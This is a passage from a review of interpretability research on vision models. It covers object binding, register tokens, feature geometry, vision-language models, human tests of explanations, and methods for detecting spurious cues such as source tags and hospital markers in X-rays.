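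For DINOv3 on everyday photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. The fitted $\lambda$ was 5.5 patches, so the distance-dependent part halves about every 3.8 patches. In another test, accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5% for objects of two to four patches but 61.6% for objects of 64 or more.

As Singal acknowledges, some decline is expected because nearby patches look alike. He gives more weight to the floor $c$, which was about 0.43 here. But the probe was trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a score of 0.43 slightly favours "different". The floor is evidence of binding only if equally distant patches from different objects score lower.

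The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two cows, than two objects of different classes. A simple measure of similarity between tokens had a gap of only five to six points, so the effect doesn't just reflect similar appearance. The probe linked parts to their wholes, such as a handle to its mug, as reliably as it linked other patches of the whole. Singal is a single independent researcher, and he compared models using one layer and one probe each, so these results need replication.

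Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, investigated how a network might work out which patches belong together. Gestalt psychologists proposed a century ago that people group elements that form a continuous line. To test this in networks, Tartaglini and Lepori drew two identical coloured blobs close together and trained the same kind of probe to tell whether two patches came from the same blob. They then rotated or rearranged the patches, which broke the outlines but kept the colours and the general location. The table compares their results with those of Li and colleagues on photographs:

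| Model | Photographs | Intact blobs | Scrambled blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "different" (photographs) or the commoner answer (blobs) | 72.6% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| DINOv2 | 87.5% | 98.7% | 87.2% |
| Supervised ViT | 84.2% | 95.5% | 84.7% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 91.3% | 81.3% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 99.0% | 87.3% |

The models in the photograph column are larger versions, except for DINOv2. Accuracy was about 10 to 12 points lower on scrambled blobs but still far above chance, so continuity helps but is not the only cue. Some of the drop may have occurred because the probes were trained only on intact blobs.

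MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches, did worst on photographs but best on blobs. Singal also found almost no binding signal in MAE on photographs. MAE may represent simple outlines well without grouping the varied parts of a real object. If so, tests on blobs would not reliably predict how a model handles photographs.

Tartaglini and Lepori also found attention heads that respond to continuous outlines, mostly in the first four layers. They compared how much attention one patch of a blob's edge received from its neighbours when it lined up with them and when it was rotated out of line. In some heads, attention was several times higher when the edge lined up. Ablating the five most sensitive heads often reduced the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. However, the clearest results come from each model's most favourable layer, and Tartaglini and Lepori call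 the ablations "somewhat preliminary".

### Tokens that describe the whole image

Some information about an image, such as its lighting, is not specific to any one patch. Timothée Darcet and colleagues found in 2023 that large vision transformers tend to store this global information in a few patch tokens, usually from plain areas of background such as sky. These tokens have much larger activations than the rest. They contain less information about their own patch and more about the whole image, so they appear in attention maps as bright spots in areas with no notable content.

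Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. Networks trained with registers stored the global information in them, and the bright spots disappeared. The DINOv2 model that Fel and colleagues studied has four registers, a class token, and 256 patch tokens.

In that model, hundreds of SAE features were active only in the registers. They responded to properties such as motion blur, lighting, artistic style and wide-angle lens distortion. Only one feature was exclusive to the class token, and it was active for every image. A heat map over the patches would miss all of the register features, even though blur or bad lighting might cause a failure.

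It is less clear how much the network depends on what the registers contain. The programme of CVF's 2026 workshop *How Do Vision Models Work?* lists "Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers" by Felipe Parodi and colleagues. The title points to the problem that setting a value to zero can disrupt later layers even if the value carries no information about the image.

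### Colours on a surface

A single direction suits a property such as "striped", which can be weak or strong, but it doesn't suit hue, because hues form a circle, as the orientations of a curve do. The circle runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* cites several studies of image models that found colours arranged by hue, saturation and lightness on smooth surfaces in the models' activations.

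The shape of a representation matters when someone wants to change it. Suppose a network represents red as (1, 0) and cyan, its opposite, as (−1, 0), with the other hues between them on a circle. A straight line from red to cyan passes through (0, 0), which represents no hue. To pass through the other hues instead, one has to follow the circle.

Goodfire demonstrated a similar effect in a small network trained to predict the next image of a car on a hill. The network represented the car's position as a point on a curve in its activation space. Moving the activation along the curve moved the predicted car smoothly up and down the hill, whereas moving it in a straight line produced garbled images or made the car jump to another place. The example is clear, but it comes from a toy network with a single moving object.

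Fel and colleagues propose a more general alternative to single directions for DINOv2. In their account, a token is a sum of several mixtures, each of which blends a few landmarks that they call archetypes:

$$x = \sum_i \sum_j z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1$$

The index $i$ runs over active groups of archetypes, such as animals or colours, and $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ in group $i$. Suppose the animal group has a rabbit at (4, 0) and a fox at (0, 4), and the colour group has brown at (−1, −1). A brown animal that is 75% rabbit and 25% fox then has the activation (3, 1) + (−1, −1) = (2, 0). No mixture can be more than 100% rabbit, so adding more and more of a "rabbit" direction eventually produces an activation that the network would never produce on its own.

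Attention provides some support for this idea. Its weights are positive and sum to one, so each head outputs a weighted average of its value vectors, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs. But the value vectors change with every image, so this alone doesn't imply that there are fixed archetypes for rabbits or brown.

The experimental support is also indirect. Straight lines between an image's tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed inside it. Mixtures of only ten archetypes per image reconstructed tokens about as well as the SAE did. Fel and colleagues describe these results as compatible evidence rather than proof. Some of them work at Goodfire, so the two sources are not fully independent.

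Directions remain useful even if this account is right. Fel and colleagues found borders, depth cues and register features with an ordinary dictionary of directions. It also contained pairs of nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so it needs two entries for opposite ends of one scale. An auditor who looks at the entries separately may miss that they are related.

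### Images inside a language model

In most vision-language models, the small network between the vision encoder and the language model is called a projector. It maps each image token $v$ to a vector of the size the language model uses for words:

$$e_v = P(v)$$

The language model then processes these vectors together with the words of the user's question. It had not been trained on images before this step, so researchers have asked whether it treats the new vectors like words.

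LLaVA, an openly available model, seems to form its representations of objects gradually across its layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, an ICLR blog post, reviews work by Neo and colleagues in which image tokens in later layers came to resemble words for the object in their patch. Blocking attention at different depths suggested that layers 1–10 process the broader context and layers 15–24 extract details of particular objects. The review also describes a study which concluded that LLaVA summarises the image in its last few image tokens, but Neo and colleagues found that blocking attention to the last row of patches made little difference.

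*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* shows that this gradual change does not happen in every model. It used sparse autoencoders trained on text to reconstruct image tokens inside the language model. Reconstruction was poor in Gemma's early layers and improved towards the last ones, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B it stayed poor throughout.

VISTA adds the reconstruction error of the text SAE to the projector's training loss. This forces image tokens into a form that the text features can describe from the start. In Gemma-2-2B with DINOv2 as the encoder, the strongest features matched something visible in the image about three times as often with VISTA. But VISTA changes the projector, so an auditor can't use the result to explain a model trained in the usual way.

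VISTA also shows how much the vision encoder matters. For features that named an object in the image, the image token with the highest activation lay inside the box around that object in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA (another self-supervised encoder), and 20.1% for CLIP. CLIP did better with larger language models, though still worse than DINOv2. CLIP learns by comparing whole images with whole captions, so training does little to make it keep information about an object in the object's own patches.

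The researchers then changed what the model reported by editing only the tokens of one object. To remove a cat, they subtracted the text SAE's "cat" direction from the cat's tokens. In 96 of 100 images, the model no longer mentioned the object, but in 49 of these it described details that were not in the image. After they removed a cat from a sofa, for example, the model described a person in a white shirt sitting there. Replacing one object with another worked without invented details in 59 of 100 images. When the researchers made the same edits with an ordinary projector, removal failed in 88 cases, so its success depended largely on the additional training.

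Such weaknesses in locating and separating objects might explain why vision-language models have failed at tasks that people find easy. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which these models struggled with scenes containing several objects that share features, such as a red circle among red squares and blue circles. Another group reported that year that leading models often miscounted how many times two lines crossed. But these studies tested models that are now several generations old, so they don't show that the models of late 2026 fail at these tasks. A new test would need new images, since the old ones may have entered the training data.

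### Similarity as people judge it

A model can recognise objects accurately and still organise them differently from people. One way to compare the two is the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between a model's vectors for images $i$ and $j$, the probability that the model picks $k$ as the odd one out is

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

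Suppose the similarity is 2 for a cow and a horse, 1 for a cow and a tractor, and 0 for a horse and a tractor. The model then picks the tractor with a probability of 67%, the horse with 24% and the cow with 9%.

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to bring vision models closer to human judgments. They argued that people organise concepts at several levels, from breeds of dog up to the difference between living and non-living things, and that vision models do not capture all of them.

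Researchers had millions of human odd-one-out choices, but these covered only 1,854 objects, too little variety to retrain a large model directly. They instead trained a teacher model to imitate the choices and used it to judge a much larger set of ImageNet photographs. Other vision models then learned from the teacher's judgments.

The retrained models matched human judgments more closely, including a new set of judgments at several levels of abstraction, and their uncertainty was more like people's. They learned new categories better from few examples and were more accurate on images that differed from their training data.

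The gain in robustness suggests that human similarity judgments contain information that models do not learn from ordinary training, but it does not establish that the retrained models recognise objects the way people do. A model could learn that a cow is more like a horse than like a tractor and still identify all three partly by their backgrounds, since farm animals often appear in similar places.

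## Whether people understand the explanations

An explanation is useful to an auditor only if the auditor can use it to predict what the network will do. Researchers long argued for their methods by showing a few clear examples, but some now test the explanations on people who did not help develop the methods. Some tests measure whether a person understands a single neuron or feature, and others measure whether a person can predict the network's answers or notice its mistakes.

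### Choosing between two images

The usual test for a single neuron is a forced choice, which Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced in 2021. A participant sees nine images that activate the neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images activates it more. A participant who guesses will be right half the time on average.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this test to find out whether larger models are easier to understand. They had reason to expect this, because a larger layer has less need for superposition and models trained on more data make decisions more like people's. They compared nine models, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and included versions of CLIP trained on 400 million images. They picked about 84 neurons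 at random from each model, and 30 people judged each neuron.

When the reference images were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, although the models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. None of the models was easier to understand than InceptionV1. For every model that Zimmermann and colleagues tested with both kinds of image, feature visualisations helped participants less than photographs did.

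Even the 80% score overstates how easy the neurons are to understand, because the two new images came from the extreme ends of each neuron's activations. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues also took the new images from the 99th percentile. Scores then dropped sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with feature visualisations. The neurons people understood best in the easier version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder one. Participants had apparently learned what the most extreme images looked like, rather than what each neuron responds to more generally.

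### Right answers without understanding

In May 2026, Colin and colleagues showed that people can do better than chance on the forced-choice test without understanding the neuron. They repeated the test on two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the neuron's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants were still right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

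The weakly activating images were still on the screen, so participants could answer by elimination. If those images show corn and one of the two new images also shows corn, the other is the better guess, whatever the neuron responds to.

Elimination helps more with some models than with others, so raw scores from different models are not comparable. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 scores 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its own, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. However, this conclusion depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 can gain at most 40 points over its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 46. Both achieve about 57% of their possible gain, so by this measure they are equally easy to understand.

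### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then designed two tests that had no second image for participants to rule out. They used these tests on features that sparse autoencoders extracted from the last layer of six vision transformers. Two of the transformers were ordinary supervised models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. The other four were foundation models, which are pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks.

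To compare similar features across models, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 groups of ImageNet classes and selected the three features that mattered most to each model in classifying it. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. A pilot study had shown that judging more features gives a steadier average than judging the same features more often.

Participants saw a feature visualisation, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and RISE heat maps showing where in each photograph it was active. In the first test, they clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the second, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

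To score a click, Colin and colleagues compare it with the heat map of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the value at the clicked point, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the map's mean value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

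If the mean lies at percentile 0.7, a click at 0.85 is halfway between the mean and the maximum and scores 0.75. A click at 0.35 scores 0.25. A click on a point of exactly average value always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. Random clicking would average only 0.40 in this example, because 70% of the pixels lie below the mean. The score makes features more comparable, but the average from random clicking still depends on how concentrated the feature's activation is.

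The table gives each model's median click score as a percentage, followed by the score for the same clicks when the heat maps come from HSIC, a different attribution method. Plausibility is the similarity, measured with CLIP, between a participant's description and the relevant parts of the feature's top images, where chance is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

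| Model | Clicks (RISE) | Clicks (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

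The supervised ViT-B did better on clicks, plausibility and agreement than all four foundation models, which are of similar size. But the size of its lead in the click test depends on the heat maps used as the answer key. ViT-B beats the best foundation model by more than six points with RISE but by only 1.4 with HSIC. ViT-S falls behind DINOv3 and CLIP with HSIC.

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. Part of the gap could also arise because the study used the features that mattered most for sorting photographs into ImageNet classes, which is the kind of task supervised models are trained to do. A foundation model may have equally understandable features that matter more for other tasks.

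Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least for this model. An auditor's confidence is therefore weak evidence that they understand a feature, and it would be safer to have them predict where the feature is active in new images.

### What makes a feature easier to understand

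Across the six models, the best predictor of the scores was locality, the degree to which a feature is active in only a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it on heat maps with $n$ pixels:

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the pixel values and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A map of four pixels with values (1, 0, 0, 0) has a locality of 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) has 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1) has 0. The rank correlation between a model's average locality and its click score was 0.91. People can look at something specific in a compact region, such as a wheel, but have to guess what the parts of a diffuse region have in common. However, RISE produced both the heat maps used to measure locality and those used to score the clicks, so some of this correlation may come from the shared method. The correlation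 between locality and agreement, which Colin and colleagues scored without heat maps, was lower, at 0.82.

Models also scored higher when their broad similarity judgments resembled people's, for instance on whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlation was 0.84 on one dataset and 0.71 on another, where it was not statistically significant. Agreement with people on finer distinctions, such as between butterfly species, did not predict the scores.

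Colin and colleagues also found no significant correlation between interpretability and how well the models classify images, outline objects or group patches, and conclude that interpretability and performance are largely independent. Six models are too few to support this, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlation between plausibility and outlining objects was −0.77, so the data are compatible with a substantial trade-off as well as with none. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models and that nearly all were the same size. They also tested only the last layer, so the ranking might differ for earlier layers.

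### Predicting answers and noticing errors

A person can understand individual features without being able to predict the whole network's answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested such predictions in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants studied examples of a classifier's answers with attribution maps, then predicted its answers to new images without maps. The experiments involved 1,150 people and covered three situations: finding a bias, working out how a network does a task that untrained people find too hard, and understanding a network's failures.

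The maps helped much more in some of these situations than in others. Colin, Fel and colleagues concluded that making maps more faithful or visually simpler was not a promising direction, and that people need to know what the network detected as well as where. Faithfulness still matters, because people can learn a rule from an unfaithful map that the network doesn't follow.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people notice errors. In 19 studies with 50 participants each, they compared Grad-CAM with three models designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image. ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with prototypes, which are typical patches from its training data, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

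In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The class names were missing, so participants had to rely on the explanations. These are the results for photographs of birds:

| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the right class when the model was right | Picked the right class when the model was wrong |
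|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

With Grad-CAM, people believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. This may be because the maps helped them identify the network's choice but gave them almost no help in judging whether it was right. When the network was wrong, participants could tell which of the four classes it had chosen in 53.6% of cases, but picked the correct class in only 26.4%.

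Kim and colleagues attribute participants' belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias and say that explanations create trust. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because no group judged predictions without them. Participants may have assumed that a computer is usually right. Barez and colleagues recommend including a group that sees no explanations, and also measuring how quickly people find the cause of an error and whether they can propose a fix.

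*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE's evaluation of prototype models for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which tend to be unreliable, and for hiding the activation values these models use. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies. This simplification may partly explain the low scores, although the full explanations might not have helped.

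Automatic scores were a poor substitute for these human tests. Participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with the Grad-CAM map's result on the pointing test, which measures how well the map locates the object. Human tests can also be cheap, since one of the Grad-CAM studies cost $70. But the participants were crowd workers, not drivers or clinicians who would use the explanations in their work. Barez and colleagues warn that explanations that make sense to interpretability researchers may be unclear to experts in other fields, and vice versa.

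People still wanted explanations, particularly where errors could do serious harm. To choose a model without explanations, participants required it to be 6.2% more accurate on average in low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for education, and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk uses, such as driving.

### The case for training more interpretable models

Most research in this area tries to improve explanations of existing models. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that the field should now turn to the models themselves, because the available methods are mature enough to compare what different models represent and compute. Researchers have largely neglected the harder question of whether the people who rely on a model can understand it. Colin, Oliver and Serre argue that understanding "can only be measured, not inferred", and they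 want independent evaluators to test it because experts may only confirm what they already expect.

If people understand some models better than others, developers could try to train models to be easier to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues called for this in 2023, after finding that scale did not help, and released their participants' responses so that others could develop automatic measures to use in training. Based on their results, Colin and colleagues propose training for features that are active in compact regions and for broad similarities that match human judgments. They point to DINOv3, which was trained to promote local features and scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 in the click test. But the two models also differ in other ways, and the descriptions of their features were about equally plausible. A better test would train the same model with and without the objective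 that promotes local features.

Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025) call for interpretable architectures in place of explanations added afterwards, because different explanation methods systematically disagree about the same model. But in the HIVE experiments, when the model was right, people picked the correct bird more often with Grad-CAM on an ordinary network than with any of the three models designed to be interpretable. Designs that seem transparent to their developers therefore still need to be tested with other people.

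Training a model for a high score also risks producing features that are easy to point to without making the model easier to predict. Some useful information, such as blur or lighting, belongs to the whole image rather than one small region. Colin and colleagues excluded features active in more than 10% of patches, so their scores mostly don't cover this kind of information. A model trained to do well on the click test might encode it in the excluded features, where the test would miss it.

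## Finding and removing spurious cues

Suppose the background matches the bird in 950 of 1,000 bird photographs, as when a duck is on water, and does not match in the other 50. A model that recognises only the background gets the 950 right and the 50 wrong. Its average accuracy is 95%, although it has learned nothing about birds.

Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of images where it does worst, is 0%. If group $g$ contains $n_g$ of the $n$ test images and the model is right on a share $a_g$ of them, the two measures are

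$$\text{average} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group} = \min_g a_g$$

A second model that correctly identifies 90% of the birds on each background scores 90% on both measures. Someone who compared only the averages would choose the model that ignores the birds.

Worst-group accuracy is a noisy measure when the group is small. If a model's true accuracy on birds on mismatched backgrounds is 70%, an estimate from 50 images has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Researchers also have to sort the images by background first, which they will do only if they already suspect the background. They need other methods to find cues they don't suspect.

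### Tags, noodles and hospital marks

Reliance on such cues is often called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to unintentional changes in his handler's posture and expression.

A well-known case in computer vision also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep network with an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. Both recognised horses accurately. Heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth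 of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the photographs, which greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but left the deep network's almost unchanged. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found the noodle cue using activation atlases, which they describe in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. To make an atlas, they ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and kept the activation vector at one random position in each. They arranged these vectors on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, divided the plane into a grid, and generated an image for the average vector in each cell. They also estimated how much each cell's average vector $h$ contributed to the score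 $z_c$ of class $c$, using the product $h \cdot \nabla_h z_c$.

When they sorted the cells by whether they favoured "wok" or "frying pan", something that looked like noodles appeared on the wok side. They suspect the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. Pasting noodles into photographs of frying pans confirmed that the cue mattered. Across ten such patches, each tested on 1,000 photographs, the answer changed to the intended class about 40% of the time.

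Not all of these patches exploited a spurious cue. A baseball patch could change the network's label from "grey whale" to "great white shark", apparently because the network used the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's teeth and gums. Baseballs don't normally appear with sharks, so removing misleading photographs from the training data would not obviously fix this error.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

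A comparison between hospitals exposed the problem in medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

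Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the higher score would therefore do well. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. If ties count as half, the AUC is

$$0.91 \times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.91 \times 0.20 + 0.09 \times 0.80) \approx 0.86$$

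This rule scored 0.861 on Zech and colleagues' test set. A network could have learned a similar rule, since another network they trained identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources. The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. Much of the 0.931 therefore seems to have come from telling the hospitals apart.

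Several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on data in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 positive X-rays, many of them from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

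Heat maps suggested why, since they sometimes highlighted the lungs but often also highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that label the body's left or right side. The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs, as they should, but also changed the markers and the image borders.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays. This changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image, which imitated a difference in how patients were positioned, also raised the predicted odds. The test in Valencia had shown that the model failed, and the explanations helped identify which cues to test.

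A test at another hospital can also miss a cue. Differences in patient positioning, for example, appeared in both datasets that DeGrave and colleagues used, so a model that relies on them could look better in Valencia than it is.

### Bird feeders, graffiti and models trained without labels

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful cues, which they define as those that can make a network predict a class when the object is absent. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, because feature visualisation on such networks produces recognisable objects instead of noise.

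The logit of class $k$ is a sum of activations multiplied by weights. Neuhaus and colleagues collected these products for all the training photographs of the class and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they varied most. This splits the logit into a constant and a contribution from each component:

$$f_k(x) = \text{const}_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

For the class "hummingbird", one component represented bird feeders, which were visible in about 15% of the training photographs. To find such cases, the researchers generated an image for each of the top 128 components and kept the ten images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person then looked for images that mainly showed something other than the class and checked them against training photographs and heat maps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second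 person reviewed the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes.

Tests on real photographs confirmed many of the spurious cues. Four different networks labelled feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Some of the feeder photographs even contained bees, which have their own ImageNet class. Since networks with different designs made the same mistakes, the training photographs are probably the main cause.

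To measure how much any ImageNet model depends on such cues, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. They kept only photographs that at least two of their four networks had misclassified. The collection therefore shows that these failures exist, but not how often they would happen on randomly chosen photographs of feeders.

Models trained without labels can also rely on spurious cues. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues used methods based on layer-wise relevance propagation to examine unsupervised models, including self-supervised ones, and reported that reliance on hidden cues is widespread among them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models that learn what normal images look like and flag unusual ones. Every model relied on spurious cues in at least some cases, but they did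 so in different ways, so combining the models reduced the problem.

### When nobody knows what to look for

These discoveries suggest that explanations are good at revealing failures, but they leave out the cues that researchers missed. To find out how often explanations work, researchers have to plant a cue and see whether people notice it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check that a model had learned the cue, they added it to test images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if adding the cue changed its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the rate was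 below 10% for all three cues.

They then compared the heat maps with a map that highlighted only the cue, using a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical. For models that relied on the tag in hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the attribution method. For models that relied on the blur, it was at most 0.21, so the heat maps hardly showed that cue even when it was in the image.

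The maps also caused false alarms. On dog photographs with a tag, plain gradient maps from normal models had a similarity of 0.76 to the tag-only map, compared with 0.71 for those from faulty models. The tag's sharp edges may be enough to make it stand out in a gradient map.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog classifiers. Only some of them were told that the training data might contain spurious cues. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

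| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the faulty model 3, one point lower than those who saw none. A 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no group clearly rejected the model. With a warning, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it. TCAV has an advantage here because it can score the cue separately, but only if someone thinks to test for it.

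The ratings suggest that explanations helped a little, at least with SmoothGrad and TCAV, where people rated the faulty model a point below the normal one. People shown influential training images were equally doubtful about both models. The task also differed from research, where people can edit images to test a suspicion, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing how well explanation methods of any type do this. Even a high score would not show whether a person notices the cue.

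### Searching systematically

Even experts can miss spurious cues when they inspect heat maps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through maps for all 20 classes in PASCAL VOC without noticing anything wrong with their deep network. They then used a method they call SpRAy, which automatically groups the heat maps for each class by similarity. In the older classifier's "horse" maps, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, source tags in upright photographs, and source tags in wide photographs.

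For the deep network, SpRAy found an unexpected group of aeroplane photographs in which the network relied on the borders. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs. Around aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. SpRAy made the pattern visible by grouping similar maps, but a person still had to recognise it as a problem.

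Systematic searches also miss cues. An earlier search of ImageNet examined the five most influential neurons for each class. It found 630 spurious features under looser criteria than those of Neuhaus and colleagues, but missed the hummingbird's feeder. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and groups them into candidate concepts for TCAV. ACE isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

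Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data instead of the network. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* described detectors that each respond to one property of an X-ray, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a detector distinguishes positive from negative X-rays in a dataset, the dataset contains a shortcut that a diagnostic model could learn. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

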